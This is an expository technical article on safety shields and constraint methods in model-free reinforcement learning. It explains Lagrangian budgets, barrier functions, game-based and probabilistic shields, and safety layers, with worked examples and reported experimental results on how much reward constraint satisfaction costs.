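# Safety shields and action modulation in model-free reinforcement learning: what constraint satisfaction costs in reward

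## How an agent learns under constraints, and where a shield acts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs and, increasingly, controllers for drones and robots. A single error can permanently damage a physical machine, for example when a robot arm exceeds its torque limit. One remedy is a shield, which checks each action the agent proposes and changes the dangerous ones before the controlled system carries them out. Researchers have built shields from logic, control theory and neural networks. All of these designs raise the question of how much reward the agent loses when a shield can override its actions, and what causes the loss.

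### The learning loop

At each time step, the agent observes the state s of its environment (for a drone, position and velocity), chooses an action a (the motor commands), and receives a numerical reward r and the next state s′. It chooses actions using a policy π, a function from states to actions or to probabilities over actions. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) models the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule p(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of each next state, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state or a time limit.

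The agent tries to maximise the return, the discounted sum of rewards from the present step onward:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ makes early rewards worth more than late ones. In an example from Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. With γ = 0, the agent would consider only the next reward.

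The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that had the exact Q-values of the best possible policy would need nothing else, since it could pick the action with the highest value in every state. In practice a neural network, the critic, estimates them. In Q-learning, each observed step moves the critic's estimate for (s, a) towards the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over the actions available in the next state. (Because those estimates are noisy, taking their maximum biases the learned values upward, an effect known as overestimation.)

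An agent can compare every action when there are only a few, as with the well-known Atari agents, which had between 4 and 18. A motor command varies continuously, so its possible values cannot all be compared. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second network, the actor, which outputs the action directly, and use the critic's estimates to adjust it. Two common examples are proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and twin-delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3). They differ in which experience they can learn from, and this matters when a shield changes the agent's actions. PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns from experience gathered by its most recent policy. TD3 is off-policy and can reuse old experience, including actions its current policy would not have chosen.

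All of these methods are model-free, meaning the agent never learns or uses the transition rule p(s′ | s, a) and sees only samples of what happened. They are attractive because they require little prior knowledge, but Schoellig and colleagues note that they need extremely large amounts of data and carry no safety guarantee of their own. They probably cannot provide one, because without a model, an agent learns that an action is dangerous by taking it or a similar one.

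The term "model-free" applies only to the learner. In the designs surveyed in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a model-free learner proposes actions, and a safety check uses a model of the system to test them. This model can be much simpler than the real dynamics, as long as it covers all the system's possible behavior that is relevant to safety. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of a delivery drone whose shield can ignore the temperature and even the destination. A model good enough to rule out collisions may be far too coarse to plan a good flight, so pairing a model-based shield with a model-free learner can make sense.

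### Budgets, prices and hard limits

A shield is not the only way to bring safety into the problem, and the main alternative changes the objective instead. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(s, a) ≥ 0, a number charged for unsafe behaviour, and a budget C. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy and K(π) for its expected total cost. The task is then to

maximise J(π) subject to K(π) ≤ C.

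The Lagrangian method turns this back into an ordinary learning problem by putting a price λ ≥ 0 on cost:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(K(π) − C).

For a fixed λ, an ordinary learner given the reward r − λc at each step would find the policy that maximises L. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives the update rule λ ← λ + η(K(π) − C) for finding the right λ, where η is a small step size and λ is never allowed below zero. λ rises when the policy's cost K(π) exceeds the limit C and falls when it is under the limit. The agent needs no model, because it learns about cost the same way it learns about reward. For that reason, Krasowski and colleagues class such methods as soft constraints, since the agent can be unsafe during training, especially at the start, and its final policy has no formal guarantee.

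Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes once per run. The fast route earns 10 at a cost of 4, the slow route earns 6 at a cost of 1, and the budget for expected cost is 2. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its expected cost is 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p, which stays within the budget as long as p is at most 1/3. Its expected reward is 6 + 4p, so the best choice is p = 1/3, which gives 7.33. If the limit of 2 applied to every run instead, the robot would always have to take the slow route and would earn 6.

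| Limit on cost | Best policy | Expected reward | Expected cost | Highest cost in a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always fast | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| At most 2 on average | Fast one run in three | 7.33 | 2 | 4 |
| At most 2 in every run | Always slow | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Under the budget, the robot has to randomise. Kushwaha and colleagues cite Eitan Altman's 1999 result that the best policy in a finite constrained problem may have to be a random mixture. They state it for problems with several constraints, but the two-route example shows that one constraint is enough to require randomising.

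When each unit of cost is penalised by λ, the fast route is worth 10 − 4λ and the slow one 6 − λ, so the two tie at λ = 4/3. This is also the reward gained per unit of extra budget. Raising C from 2 to 3 lets the robot take the fast route two thirds of the time, which increases its average reward by 4/3 to 8.67. But at the tie, every mixture of the two routes has the same penalised reward, so the learner has no reason to prefer the one-third mixture. When λ is slightly below 4/3, the learner always takes the fast route and exceeds the budget by 2 per run, so λ rises. When λ is slightly above 4/3, it always takes the slow route and stays under budget by 1, so λ falls. λ ends up oscillating around 4/3, with one fast run for every two slow ones. This gives the right mixture averaged over training, but at any given moment the policy always takes the same route. If training stops while that is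 the fast route, the robot keeps a policy that costs twice the budget.

This kind of oscillation is a common problem in practice. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats it as a feedback control problem, with the measured cost as the quantity to regulate, and reduces the oscillation with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The standard update rule is a special case of that controller.

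However well an algorithm is tuned, a budget on average cost still allows individual episodes to go far over it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten reaches four times the budget. They then tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with that budget, running each trained policy for 100 episodes. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average. The one that met it, trained with constrained policy optimisation, had a mean cost of 19 and a worst-tenth cost of 139, and its return was 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of the others. Each result comes from between one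 and four training runs, so the exact multiples are uncertain, but none of the policies came close to being safe in its worst episodes.

Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter methods on the navigation tasks dense with hazards, but return fell towards zero and the cost in the worst tenth of episodes still stayed above roughly 130. On simulated running robots with a speed limit, several methods, including plain Lagrangian ones trained with a lower internal budget, brought the worst episodes within budget and kept the return. This is probably because a runner can be slow enough and still run well in most episodes, whereas safe episodes in the navigation tasks were either rare or earned little.

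Many safety requirements are not averages in the first place. Kushwaha and colleagues list torque limits on robot arms, minimum distances between cars, and altitude corridors for drones, all of which have to hold at every moment. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses such a state-wise constraint as a function of the state that must never rise above zero:

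g(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every step t.

In the route example, each run is a single decision, so a limit on every run is the same as a limit on every step. In a longer task, the limit on every step, or state-wise constraint, is stricter. It is also hard to learn from reward and cost alone, and engineers usually enforce it from outside the learner. The limit can also be derived from a budget, as in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a runtime layer calculates a threshold for each step from the remaining budget and time, then adjusts the proposed action to satisfy it.

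### Where the shield acts

A shield adds one stage to the loop. The task policy, trained to earn reward, proposes an action a. The shield takes the state and a as input and sends an executed action ã to the system, which returns the next state and the reward. Some shields act earlier in the loop and offer the agent only safe actions to choose from (masking). Others act after the proposal and, if it is unsafe, substitute a safe action (replacement) or the nearest safe one (projection).

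A safety filter is a shield that leaves safe proposals alone and corrects the others, usually as little as possible. As a formula:

ã = the action a′ that minimises ‖a′ − a‖² subject to φ(s, a′) = 1.

Here φ is the safety condition, which equals 1 when the check has verified that action a′ is safe in state s. The filter leaves the proposed action unchanged if it passes the check, and otherwise sends the system the closest action that does. The formula does not include reward, and a more distant safe action may well earn more than the nearest one.

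Nearly all the difficulty is in finding the condition φ, which must do more than check that the next state is free of violations. A car moving at 20 metres per second towards a wall ten metres away has not hit anything yet. But if its brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second each second, it needs 25 metres to stop, and no action can prevent a crash. φ must therefore keep the system in feasible states, from which some sequence of actions avoids every future violation. There are several ways to obtain such a condition.

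A control barrier function does it with a single inequality. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start from a function h of the state that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. The function qualifies as a control barrier function if in every state some available action satisfies

ḣ(s, a) ≥ −α(h(s)),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under the action, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set h is large, so the right-hand side is very negative and the system may head for the boundary quickly. As h shrinks, so does the permitted speed of approach, and on the boundary itself h may not fall at all. A system that starts in the safe set and obeys the inequality never leaves it. When the action enters the dynamics linearly, the inequality is linear in the action too, and the filter becomes a small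 quadratic program that a computer can solve at every control step. Finding h is the hard part. Distance to the wall will not do for the car, since at high speed there are states with plenty of distance and no action that satisfies the inequality.

A set of states is invariant if, from every state in it, some allowed action keeps the system in the set. The filter can therefore require only that the next state be in the set. Reachability analysis can compute the largest such set, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

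A predictive model lets the filter plan a short trajectory that begins with the candidate action, satisfies the constraints throughout, and ends in a small invariant set. Schoellig and colleagues point out that this replaces computing a large safe set in advance with solving an optimisation problem while the system runs.

A learned safety critic is a network that learns from experience to estimate how much cost or danger will follow an action. The filter accepts actions whose estimates are below a threshold. The critic doesn't need a model of the environment, but its estimates can be wrong.

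### Three ways to lose reward

The reward that disappears between an unconstrained agent and a shielded one has three possible causes. Let J_free be the best return without any constraint, J_con the best return under the true constraint, J_shield the best return any policy could earn behind the shield, and J_learned what the agent actually earns after training. Then

J_free − J_learned = (J_free − J_con) + (J_con − J_shield) + (J_shield − J_learned).

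The first difference is the reward lost to the constraint itself. The delivery robot loses 2.67 under the average budget and 4 under the limit on every run, and no shield can recover that loss, however well it is designed. In one demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated drone carries a package past buildings in gusty wind. A shield that tolerated no risk sent the drone the long way round, for a lower final reward, while shields that tolerated a risk of 3 or 5 per cent left open a shorter path between the buildings.

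J_con − J_shield is the reward lost when the shield is stricter than the constraint. Suppose the delivery robot's shield adds a margin to each cost estimate to allow for error. With any margin above 1, even the slow route's estimate exceeds the limit of 2, so the robot stays parked and earns nothing. Barrier functions can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose a robot is 4 metres from a wall, moves up to 3 metres per step and can stop at will. If h is its distance from the wall and may shrink by at most half in one step, the filter cuts a proposed move of 3 metres to 2, although the full move would have left the robot 1 metre from the wall.

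Some of this is unavoidable in any shield with a formal guarantee. The actions that a check can verify as safe are, as Krasowski and colleagues put it in set notation, a subset of the actions that are safe, and the check has to turn down the remainder. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, identify a more specific cause in shields that keep an emergency manoeuvre in reserve. Such a shield asks whether the manoeuvre would still work, and so it may step in where the task policy would have stayed safe by itself. (A shield with errors in the other direction, such as a poorly trained safety critic, can make this difference negative. It lets the agent earn more than the constraint permits, by violating it.)

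The remaining gap, J_shield − J_learned, comes from learning. Even if the best policy behind the shield is good, the agent may fail to find it. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set, so the agent gathers more experience there than in the interior. The learner may also credit the reward to the action it proposed when the system received a different one. The effect on the Q-values depends partly on whether the learner treats the shield as part of its policy or as part of the environment. In principle, a shield whose corrections stay fixed over time does not harm convergence, since the shield and environment together form another Markov decision process. But this applies to algorithms that are guaranteed to converge, and deep networks trained on limited data have no such guarantee.

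A shield can also help learning. In another demonstration from the Communications of the ACM article, a drone had to deliver packages and avoid colliding with a second drone. The shielded agent never violated safety, and it converged to a similar reward in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. J_free is by definition the highest return available, but the unshielded agent in an experiment has to learn its policy and usually falls short of J_free, so the measured loss can be negative.

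Experiments rarely report these differences separately. Instead, they report the return, the violations during training, the violations in use, and the number of interventions. Returns are comparable only if they measure the same thing, and some agents train on reward minus a correction penalty, which is deducted when the shield intervenes. Violations during training matter most when the agent learns on real hardware, since a crash in a simulator only wastes time. Averaging violations in use over episodes can hide what Tetteh and Fleming found in the worst tenth. Interventions are the steps at which the executed action differs from the proposed one. A low count means either that the task policy has learned to avoid danger or that the shield is allowing too many unsafe actions, and only the violation count can distinguish the two. A high intervention count at the end of training means that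 the task policy still depends on the shield and would probably be unsafe without it, unless the shield is much stricter than necessary.

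## Shields computed from logic and probability for discrete actions

When an agent has only a few actions and its environment has a finite number of states, a computer can work out the safety condition φ exactly before training begins. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) does this with methods developed for building provably correct controllers. Its running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Once per second the agent opens or closes an inlet valve, and it earns more reward the less energy the heater uses. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

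### A safety rule as a two-player game

Alshiekh and colleagues write such rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of steps. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". Two of the tank's four rules are

G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

Under the second formula, a valve that is open now and closed at the next step must stay closed for the two steps after that. A standard algorithm turns rules of this kind into an automaton, a small state machine that enters an error state when a rule is broken. The tank's automaton counts the seconds since the valve last switched.

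The shield also needs an abstraction of the environment. For the tank, the abstraction lists the changes in water level that can follow each action, without probabilities or any information about energy. The automaton and the abstraction together define a game. The agent picks a valve setting, an imaginary opponent picks any change in level that the abstraction allows, and the agent loses if the automaton reaches its error state. The tank's game has 602 states.

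*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes how to solve such a game. The algorithm starts with the set of states in which a rule is already broken. It then repeatedly adds every state in which the opponent can force the agent into the set, whatever the agent does, until the set stops growing. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe forever. An action is safe (φ = 1) if every possible reply leaves the agent in the winning region.

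Arithmetic confirms the result for the tank. If the valve opens at 93 litres, at most 6 litres can flow in during the three seconds before it may close again, raising the level to 99. At 94 litres the tank could reach 100, so the shield blocks opening above 93. Closing the valve at 4 litres leaves at least 1 litre after three seconds, but closing it at 3 could empty the tank, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4.

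The guarantee depends on the abstraction, so if the valve ever let in 3 litres per second, a tank at 93 litres could overflow despite the shield. Within the abstraction, the shield blocks as little as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for each blocked action, some environment consistent with the abstraction exists in which the action would create a risk that no later behaviour could remove. Any reward lost because the shield is stricter than the constraint (J_con − J_shield) therefore comes from the coarseness of the abstraction. For example, if the real inflow were always 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 96 litres would be safe, but the shield would still block it.

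### Corrections and what the agent learns from them

The same winning region supports both masking, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive shielding, and replacement, which they call post-posed shielding. Replacement also works with a finished policy that cannot take a list of safe actions as input. With replacement, the agent can submit several ranked actions instead of one. The shield then executes the highest-ranked safe action and chooses an unranked action only if all the ranked ones are unsafe.

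After a correction, the agent updates the Q-value of the executed action with the observed reward, as usual. Alshiekh and colleagues allow the rejected action to receive either the same reward or a punishment, which is a fixed negative reward. Suppose the tank holds 95 litres, the agent proposes "open", and the shield keeps the valve closed. The step earns a reward of −1, and the discounted value of the next state is 5, so the target for "close" is 4. If "open" receives the same reward, its target is also 4, and the agent learns no preference between the two actions. With a punishment of −10, the target for "open" is −5, and the agent soon prefers "close".

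The shield must stay on after training in both cases. An agent that gives both actions the same reward may learn a policy that proposes many unsafe actions, which is harmless only while the shield corrects them. Punishing unsafe proposals makes them rarer but is not guaranteed to eliminate them.

Tabular Q-learning converges to the best policy in any finite Markov decision process if it tries every action in every state often enough and its step sizes shrink suitably. With a shield, this guarantee holds only if the shield's rule for replacing actions stays fixed throughout training. The shield may choose a substitute at random, as long as the probabilities depend only on the state and the proposed action.

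The agent must also receive the shield's internal state. In the tank, that state includes the time since the valve last switched. An agent that observed only the water level could not tell whether "close" at 50 litres would close the valve or have no effect. For simpler rules, such as never touching a wall, the current state of the environment can be enough. These conditions affect only learning, and the safety guarantee holds for any agent.

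### What the first experiments found

In a 9 × 9 grid world, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded and unshielded agents both reached the maximum reward, but the shielded one learned faster. A second unshielded agent, trained with a large penalty for unsafe actions, never reached the maximum.

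In an experiment on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent, reward depended on how the shield corrected the agent's actions. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the best path. Agents that proposed one action at a time or received punishments settled on worse paths. Punishment should not change which policy is best, since a policy that proposes only safe actions never incurs it. The lost reward was therefore due to a failure of learning (J_shield − J_learned).

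In the other tests, the shield either sped up learning or made no difference to reward:

- A simulated car steered by a deep Q-network learned faster with a shield and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.
- In the water tank, every agent found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones needed much less time.
- In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield enforced two rules about when a submarine must surface and when it may not. The agent's score was about the same as without the shield.
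- In a maze similar to Pac-Man, which Alshiekh and colleagues added in the version published in 2018, the shielded agent cleared the maze from the first episode onward.

None of these tasks offered much reward for breaking the rules, and most penalised violations. The constraint itself therefore reduced reward little or not at all, and the experiments could not show how much a shield reduces reward when dangerous behaviour would earn more.

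### Limiting risk instead of excluding it

A shield computed from a game against a worst-case opponent guards against unlikely accidents as strictly as likely ones, like the zero-risk shield that sent the delivery drone on a longer route. In some environments the winning region is empty, so no such shield exists.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replaced the opponent with probabilities. Their shield calculates the risk of each action, which is the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. It allows action a in state s if

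δ · risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s,

where δ is a threshold between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. (Their introduction describes δ as a permitted increase in risk, but in the formal definition it is a ratio, and a higher value is stricter.)

Suppose an agent at a junction can choose between three corridors, and the lowest risk among them is 0.02. With δ = 0.4, the shield allows corridors with a risk of up to 0.02/0.4 = 0.05. With δ = 0.8, the limit falls to 0.025.

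| Corridor | Risk | Expected reward | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.02 | 2 | allowed | allowed |
| Middle | 0.04 | 5 | allowed | blocked |
| Short | 0.20 | 9 | blocked | blocked |

Without a shield, the agent would take the short corridor and earn a reward of 9. The looser shield reduces the reward to 5 and the risk to 0.04. The stricter one halves that risk to 0.02 but reduces the reward to 2.

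Because the rule is a ratio, its strictness depends on the situation. If one corridor had no risk, any δ above zero would block every corridor with any risk, even one in a million. If the safest corridor had a risk of 0.3, δ = 0.4 would allow risks up to 0.75. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents newer software that uses a fixed limit on risk instead and, when no action meets it, allows only the least risky ones. Pranger and Könighofer tested limits of 0.01 and 0.001 in a grid world where the agent could slip into lava. With either limit, the shielded agent earned high reward early in training and had few accidents, while the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in.

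Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man. They left the positions of the remaining dots out of the model because these affect the score but not the danger, which reduced the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². The shield looked ten steps ahead, using ghost behaviour they had estimated from games in smaller mazes. The agent earned 10 points per dot, lost 1 per step, gained 500 for clearing the maze and lost 500 when a ghost caught it. The results are averages over 300 training episodes.

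| Maze and ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

Much of the improvement comes from the game's scoring, which makes a win worth 1,000 points more than a loss. In the smallest maze, the win rate rose by 80 percentage points, which accounts for about 800 of the 895 points gained. The shield helped less against three or four ghosts because it looks only ten steps ahead, which is too few to avoid being surrounded. In a simulated warehouse, where a forklift had to avoid other vehicles, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the average score from −186 to 420.

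These experiments also used iterative weakening, which lowers δ when the agent stops making progress and restores it afterwards. This can free an agent that the shield has trapped, but the corrections then change over time, so the convergence guarantee no longer applies.

A more serious weakness of this type of probabilistic shield is that small risks can add up. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the total risk over four steps must not exceed 0.1, and the agent can take a certain risky action only once without exceeding that limit. The shield allows the action at every step, because each time the agent could still behave safely from then on. An agent that takes it every time therefore exceeds the limit without the shield ever blocking it.

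### Learning the model and the shield together

Calculating risk requires the transition probabilities, which engineers rarely know. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that the possible transitions are known. Their method estimates the probabilities while a Q-learning agent trains and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

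The estimates are intervals that narrow as data accumulate. Suppose an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10 and 30 per cent, and the limit is 20 per cent. A robust shield uses the worst case, 30 per cent, and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the best case, 10 per cent, and allows it. The default shield in the experiments was robust. It allowed an action if the agent could then stay safe for 100 steps with at least 95 per cent probability. If no action qualified, it allowed only those within one percentage point of the safest.

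A robust shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield when it explored at random, in 5 per cent of steps. When they restricted exploration to actions the shield permitted, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments. However, free exploration leads to some violations during training.

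At the start, nearly every action looked unsafe. The first update, at episode 1,000, usually produced a very different shield, and reward dropped in three of the environments. The agent had learned its Q-values under the old shield, and many no longer applied. Reward recovered over the following episodes as the policy adapted.

Updating more often was sometimes much worse. In an environment where an ant had to get past a predator, the final policy earned a reward of −10.7 and was unsafe in 9.7 per cent of episodes when updates came every 250 episodes. With updates every 1,500 episodes, it earned 6.2 and was unsafe in 3.7 per cent. But in another environment, with sinkholes to avoid, the shorter intervals gave higher rewards.

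Shielding most clearly reduced reward in an environment where the agent collected rewards near a gravity well. The unshielded agent earned 30.4, but 99.2 per cent of its episodes were unsafe. With a shield computed from the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.9 and 4.5 per cent of episodes were unsafe. With the adaptive shield, about 4 per cent were unsafe, but the agent earned only 8.3. Enforcing safety therefore reduced reward by roughly 10 points, and not knowing the model reduced it by another 12, because the shield was stricter and learning was harder. The number of steps the shield looked ahead also had a large effect.

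| Steps ahead | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.6 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.2 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.4 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.3 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.2 | 1.5% |

A shield can be ineffective if its horizon is too short. In an environment with a choice between two roads, each 100 steps long, shields with horizons of 75 steps or fewer let the agent take the more rewarding road, and 40.1 per cent of episodes ended in a violation. When the horizon was 100 steps, the agent took the safe road and had no violations, but its reward fell from 9.6 to 5.1.

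Robust estimates did not always make the agent safer. In an aircraft collision task, 8.3 per cent of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, although the shield's limit was 5 per cent. The agent had found a mediocre route early and collected most of its data there. That route therefore looked safer than less explored ones, and the shield kept the agent on it.

### Robust shields from samples collected beforehand

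*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead collects the data before training. It draws between 10 and 20,000 samples from a simulator for each state-action pair and calculates intervals that together contain all the true probabilities with 95 per cent confidence. The shield must work for the worst probabilities within those intervals.

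The shield also tracks a risk budget to prevent small risks from adding up. Suppose the agent may violate the rule with a total probability of at most 0.1, and it takes an action with a 5 per cent chance of immediate disaster. If it survives, its remaining budget is (0.1 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 0.053. It can take the same gamble once more, which leaves less than 0.003, and after that the shield blocks the action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows stays within the limit, provided the intervals contain the true probabilities.

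With few samples, the worst case is very pessimistic. If an action has caused no accident in 10 trials, the upper end of a 95 per cent interval for its accident probability is still 31 per cent. It takes 72 trials without an accident to bring this bound below 5 per cent. The actual method needs more trials, because all the intervals must be correct at once.

The experiments covered two versions each of Pac-Man, a grid world with bombs, and a media-streaming task. In a version of Pac-Man where the agent's moves could slip, the smallest samples were too small to construct a shield that met the safety limit. Where a shield could be built from few samples, agents trained with it were much safer than required but earned low rewards. With larger samples, rewards approached those earned with a shield built from the true model. With small and medium-sized samples, agents often earned more when the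 shield treated the estimated probabilities as exact, but they frequently broke the safety limit.

The robust shield stays the same throughout training, so it avoids the sudden drop in reward that Brorholt and colleagues observed. But it requires a simulator in which accidents during sampling do no harm. Both methods also require a finite set of safety-relevant states, but a drone's position and speed vary continuously. A learned safety critic can estimate risk for such systems, but it does not provide the shields' guarantees.

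## A safety layer that looks one step ahead

The operators of a data centre or a robot rarely know transition probabilities, but they often have logs that show how each action changed the sensor readings one step later. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) presents a shield for continuous actions that can learn from such logs. The shield is a safety layer added after the last layer of the policy network. It predicts safety signals, which are measurable quantities such as a temperature or the distance to a wall, and replaces an unsafe proposed action with the nearest one that keeps the predicted signals within their limits.

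### A linear prediction

The layer predicts the next value of a signal z with the formula

z(s′) ≈ z(s) + k(s) · a.

Here z(s) is the current reading, and the sensitivity k(s) is the change in the signal per unit of each component of the action. A small neural network computes k from the state, so the sensitivity can vary between states, but within one state the prediction is linear in the action. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and measured readings.

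Dalal and colleagues collected their data by letting the agent act at random for 1,000 episodes per task before reinforcement learning began. They also tried keeping one random action for a whole episode. This made the predictions more accurate but the safety layer less effective, so a low prediction error does not guarantee a good shield. The random episodes stopped when the agent broke a limit, so data collection could include violations. On a real plant, a conservative backup controller would take over at that point.

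### Solving for the nearest safe action

With a single limit z_max, the layer has to

minimise ½‖ã − a‖² subject to z + k · ã ≤ z_max.

For an unsafe proposal a, the nearest safe action lies exactly on the limit. Changing the action at right angles to k has no effect on the predicted signal, so the shortest correction runs along k:

ã = a − λk.

Substituting this into z + k · ã = z_max gives z + k · a − λ‖k‖² = z_max, and therefore

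λ = max(0, (z + k · a − z_max) / ‖k‖²).

The numerator is the predicted excess over the limit, and the maximum sets λ to zero when there is no excess. λ is a Lagrange multiplier, like the weight on cost in the Lagrangian method, but the layer recalculates it at every step.

Suppose the signal is 0.5, the limit is 1, the sensitivity is 2 and the agent proposes an action of 0.5. The predicted signal is 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is 0.5 above the limit. Then λ = 0.5/4 = 0.125, and the corrected action is 0.5 − 0.125 × 2 = 0.25. With this action, the predicted signal is 1.

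With two action components, the layer makes a larger change to the more influential one. If the sensitivities are 2 and 1 and the agent proposes (0.5, 0.5), the predicted signal is 2, which exceeds the limit by 1. This gives λ = 1/5 and a corrected action of (0.1, 0.3).

Dalal and colleagues had first tried a general network that took the state and action together. It also led to safe corrections, but finding each one required gradient descent, which had several settings to tune. The closed-form solution takes three lines of code, and gradients can pass through it during training.

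### The ball and the spaceship

They tested the layer on four simulated tasks, using deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the predecessor of TD3, as the learner. In two of the tasks, the agent set the velocity of a ball that had to follow a moving target, along a line or inside a cube. The ball had to stay between 0 and 1 in each direction, but the layer used limits of 0.1 and 0.9 to leave room for corrections. In the other two tasks, the agent fired the thrusters of a spaceship to reach a target in a corridor or a walled arena. The spaceship earned 1,000 points at the target and nothing elsewhere. Every violation ended the episode.

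Dalal and colleagues compared the safety layer with plain DDPG and with reward shaping, which deducted a penalty whenever the agent came within a set margin of a boundary. They tried six margins per task. A significant share of episodes still ended in a violation at every margin, and the best margin differed from task to task.

With the safety layer, the agent had no violations in any of the ten training runs on any task. It also earned the highest return in both ball tasks and learned faster. In the spaceship tasks, it was the only agent that learned to reach the target. Reward shaping produced strongly negative returns there, but the task has no negative rewards, so those returns must include the penalties and are not directly comparable with the others.

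The layer improved reward because, as in most of the grid-world experiments, the agent could not earn more by acting dangerously. The ball's target always stayed between 0.2 and 0.8, well inside the layer's limits, so neither the constraint nor the layer's extra strictness ruled out a good policy. Without the layer, early violations ended episodes before the agent had found much reward.

### Several limits at once

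The closed-form solution assumes that at most one constraint requires a correction at a time. When there are several constraints, the layer calculates λ for each and corrects only for the one with the largest λ.

Suppose a robot near a corner has two signals, both at 0.5 with a limit of 1. The first signal rises one-for-one with the first action component, and the second with the second component. If the agent proposes (1, 0.8), the predicted signals are 1.5 and 1.3. The layer corrects only the first signal and executes (0.5, 0.8), which leaves the second at 1.3. The nearest action that satisfies both limits is (0.5, 0.5).

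Corners caused no problems in the ball and spaceship tasks. For other systems, Dalal and colleagues suggest combining signals into one, such as the distance to the nearer of two walls, but they tried this only briefly. *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation* (2025) develops a similar idea for control barrier functions, merging several into one smooth function that again has a closed-form correction.

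*OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) instead solves the full optimisation problem at every step, for an industrial robot arm with six joints. Its safety layer finds the nearest joint movement that satisfies 20 collision constraints and 36 limits on joint position, velocity and torque. Near an obstacle, the collision constraints limit the arm's approach speed in the same way as a control barrier function. The joint limits come from the manufacturer's description of the robot, and the researchers built simplified shapes of its parts by hand for calculating distances, so the layer does not learn the constraints. Solving the problem added about 4 milliseconds to a 60-millisecond step.

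In simulation, the arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. Pham and colleagues compared different ways of learning from the corrected steps, running each for 7,000 episodes.

| Layer | Actions used for learning | Episodes to reach an average reward of 700 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Proposed | 5,350 | 7 h 53 min |
| On | Proposed | 4,950 | 8 h 49 min |
| On | Executed | Not reached | – |
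| On | Both | 3,250 | 5 h 48 min |

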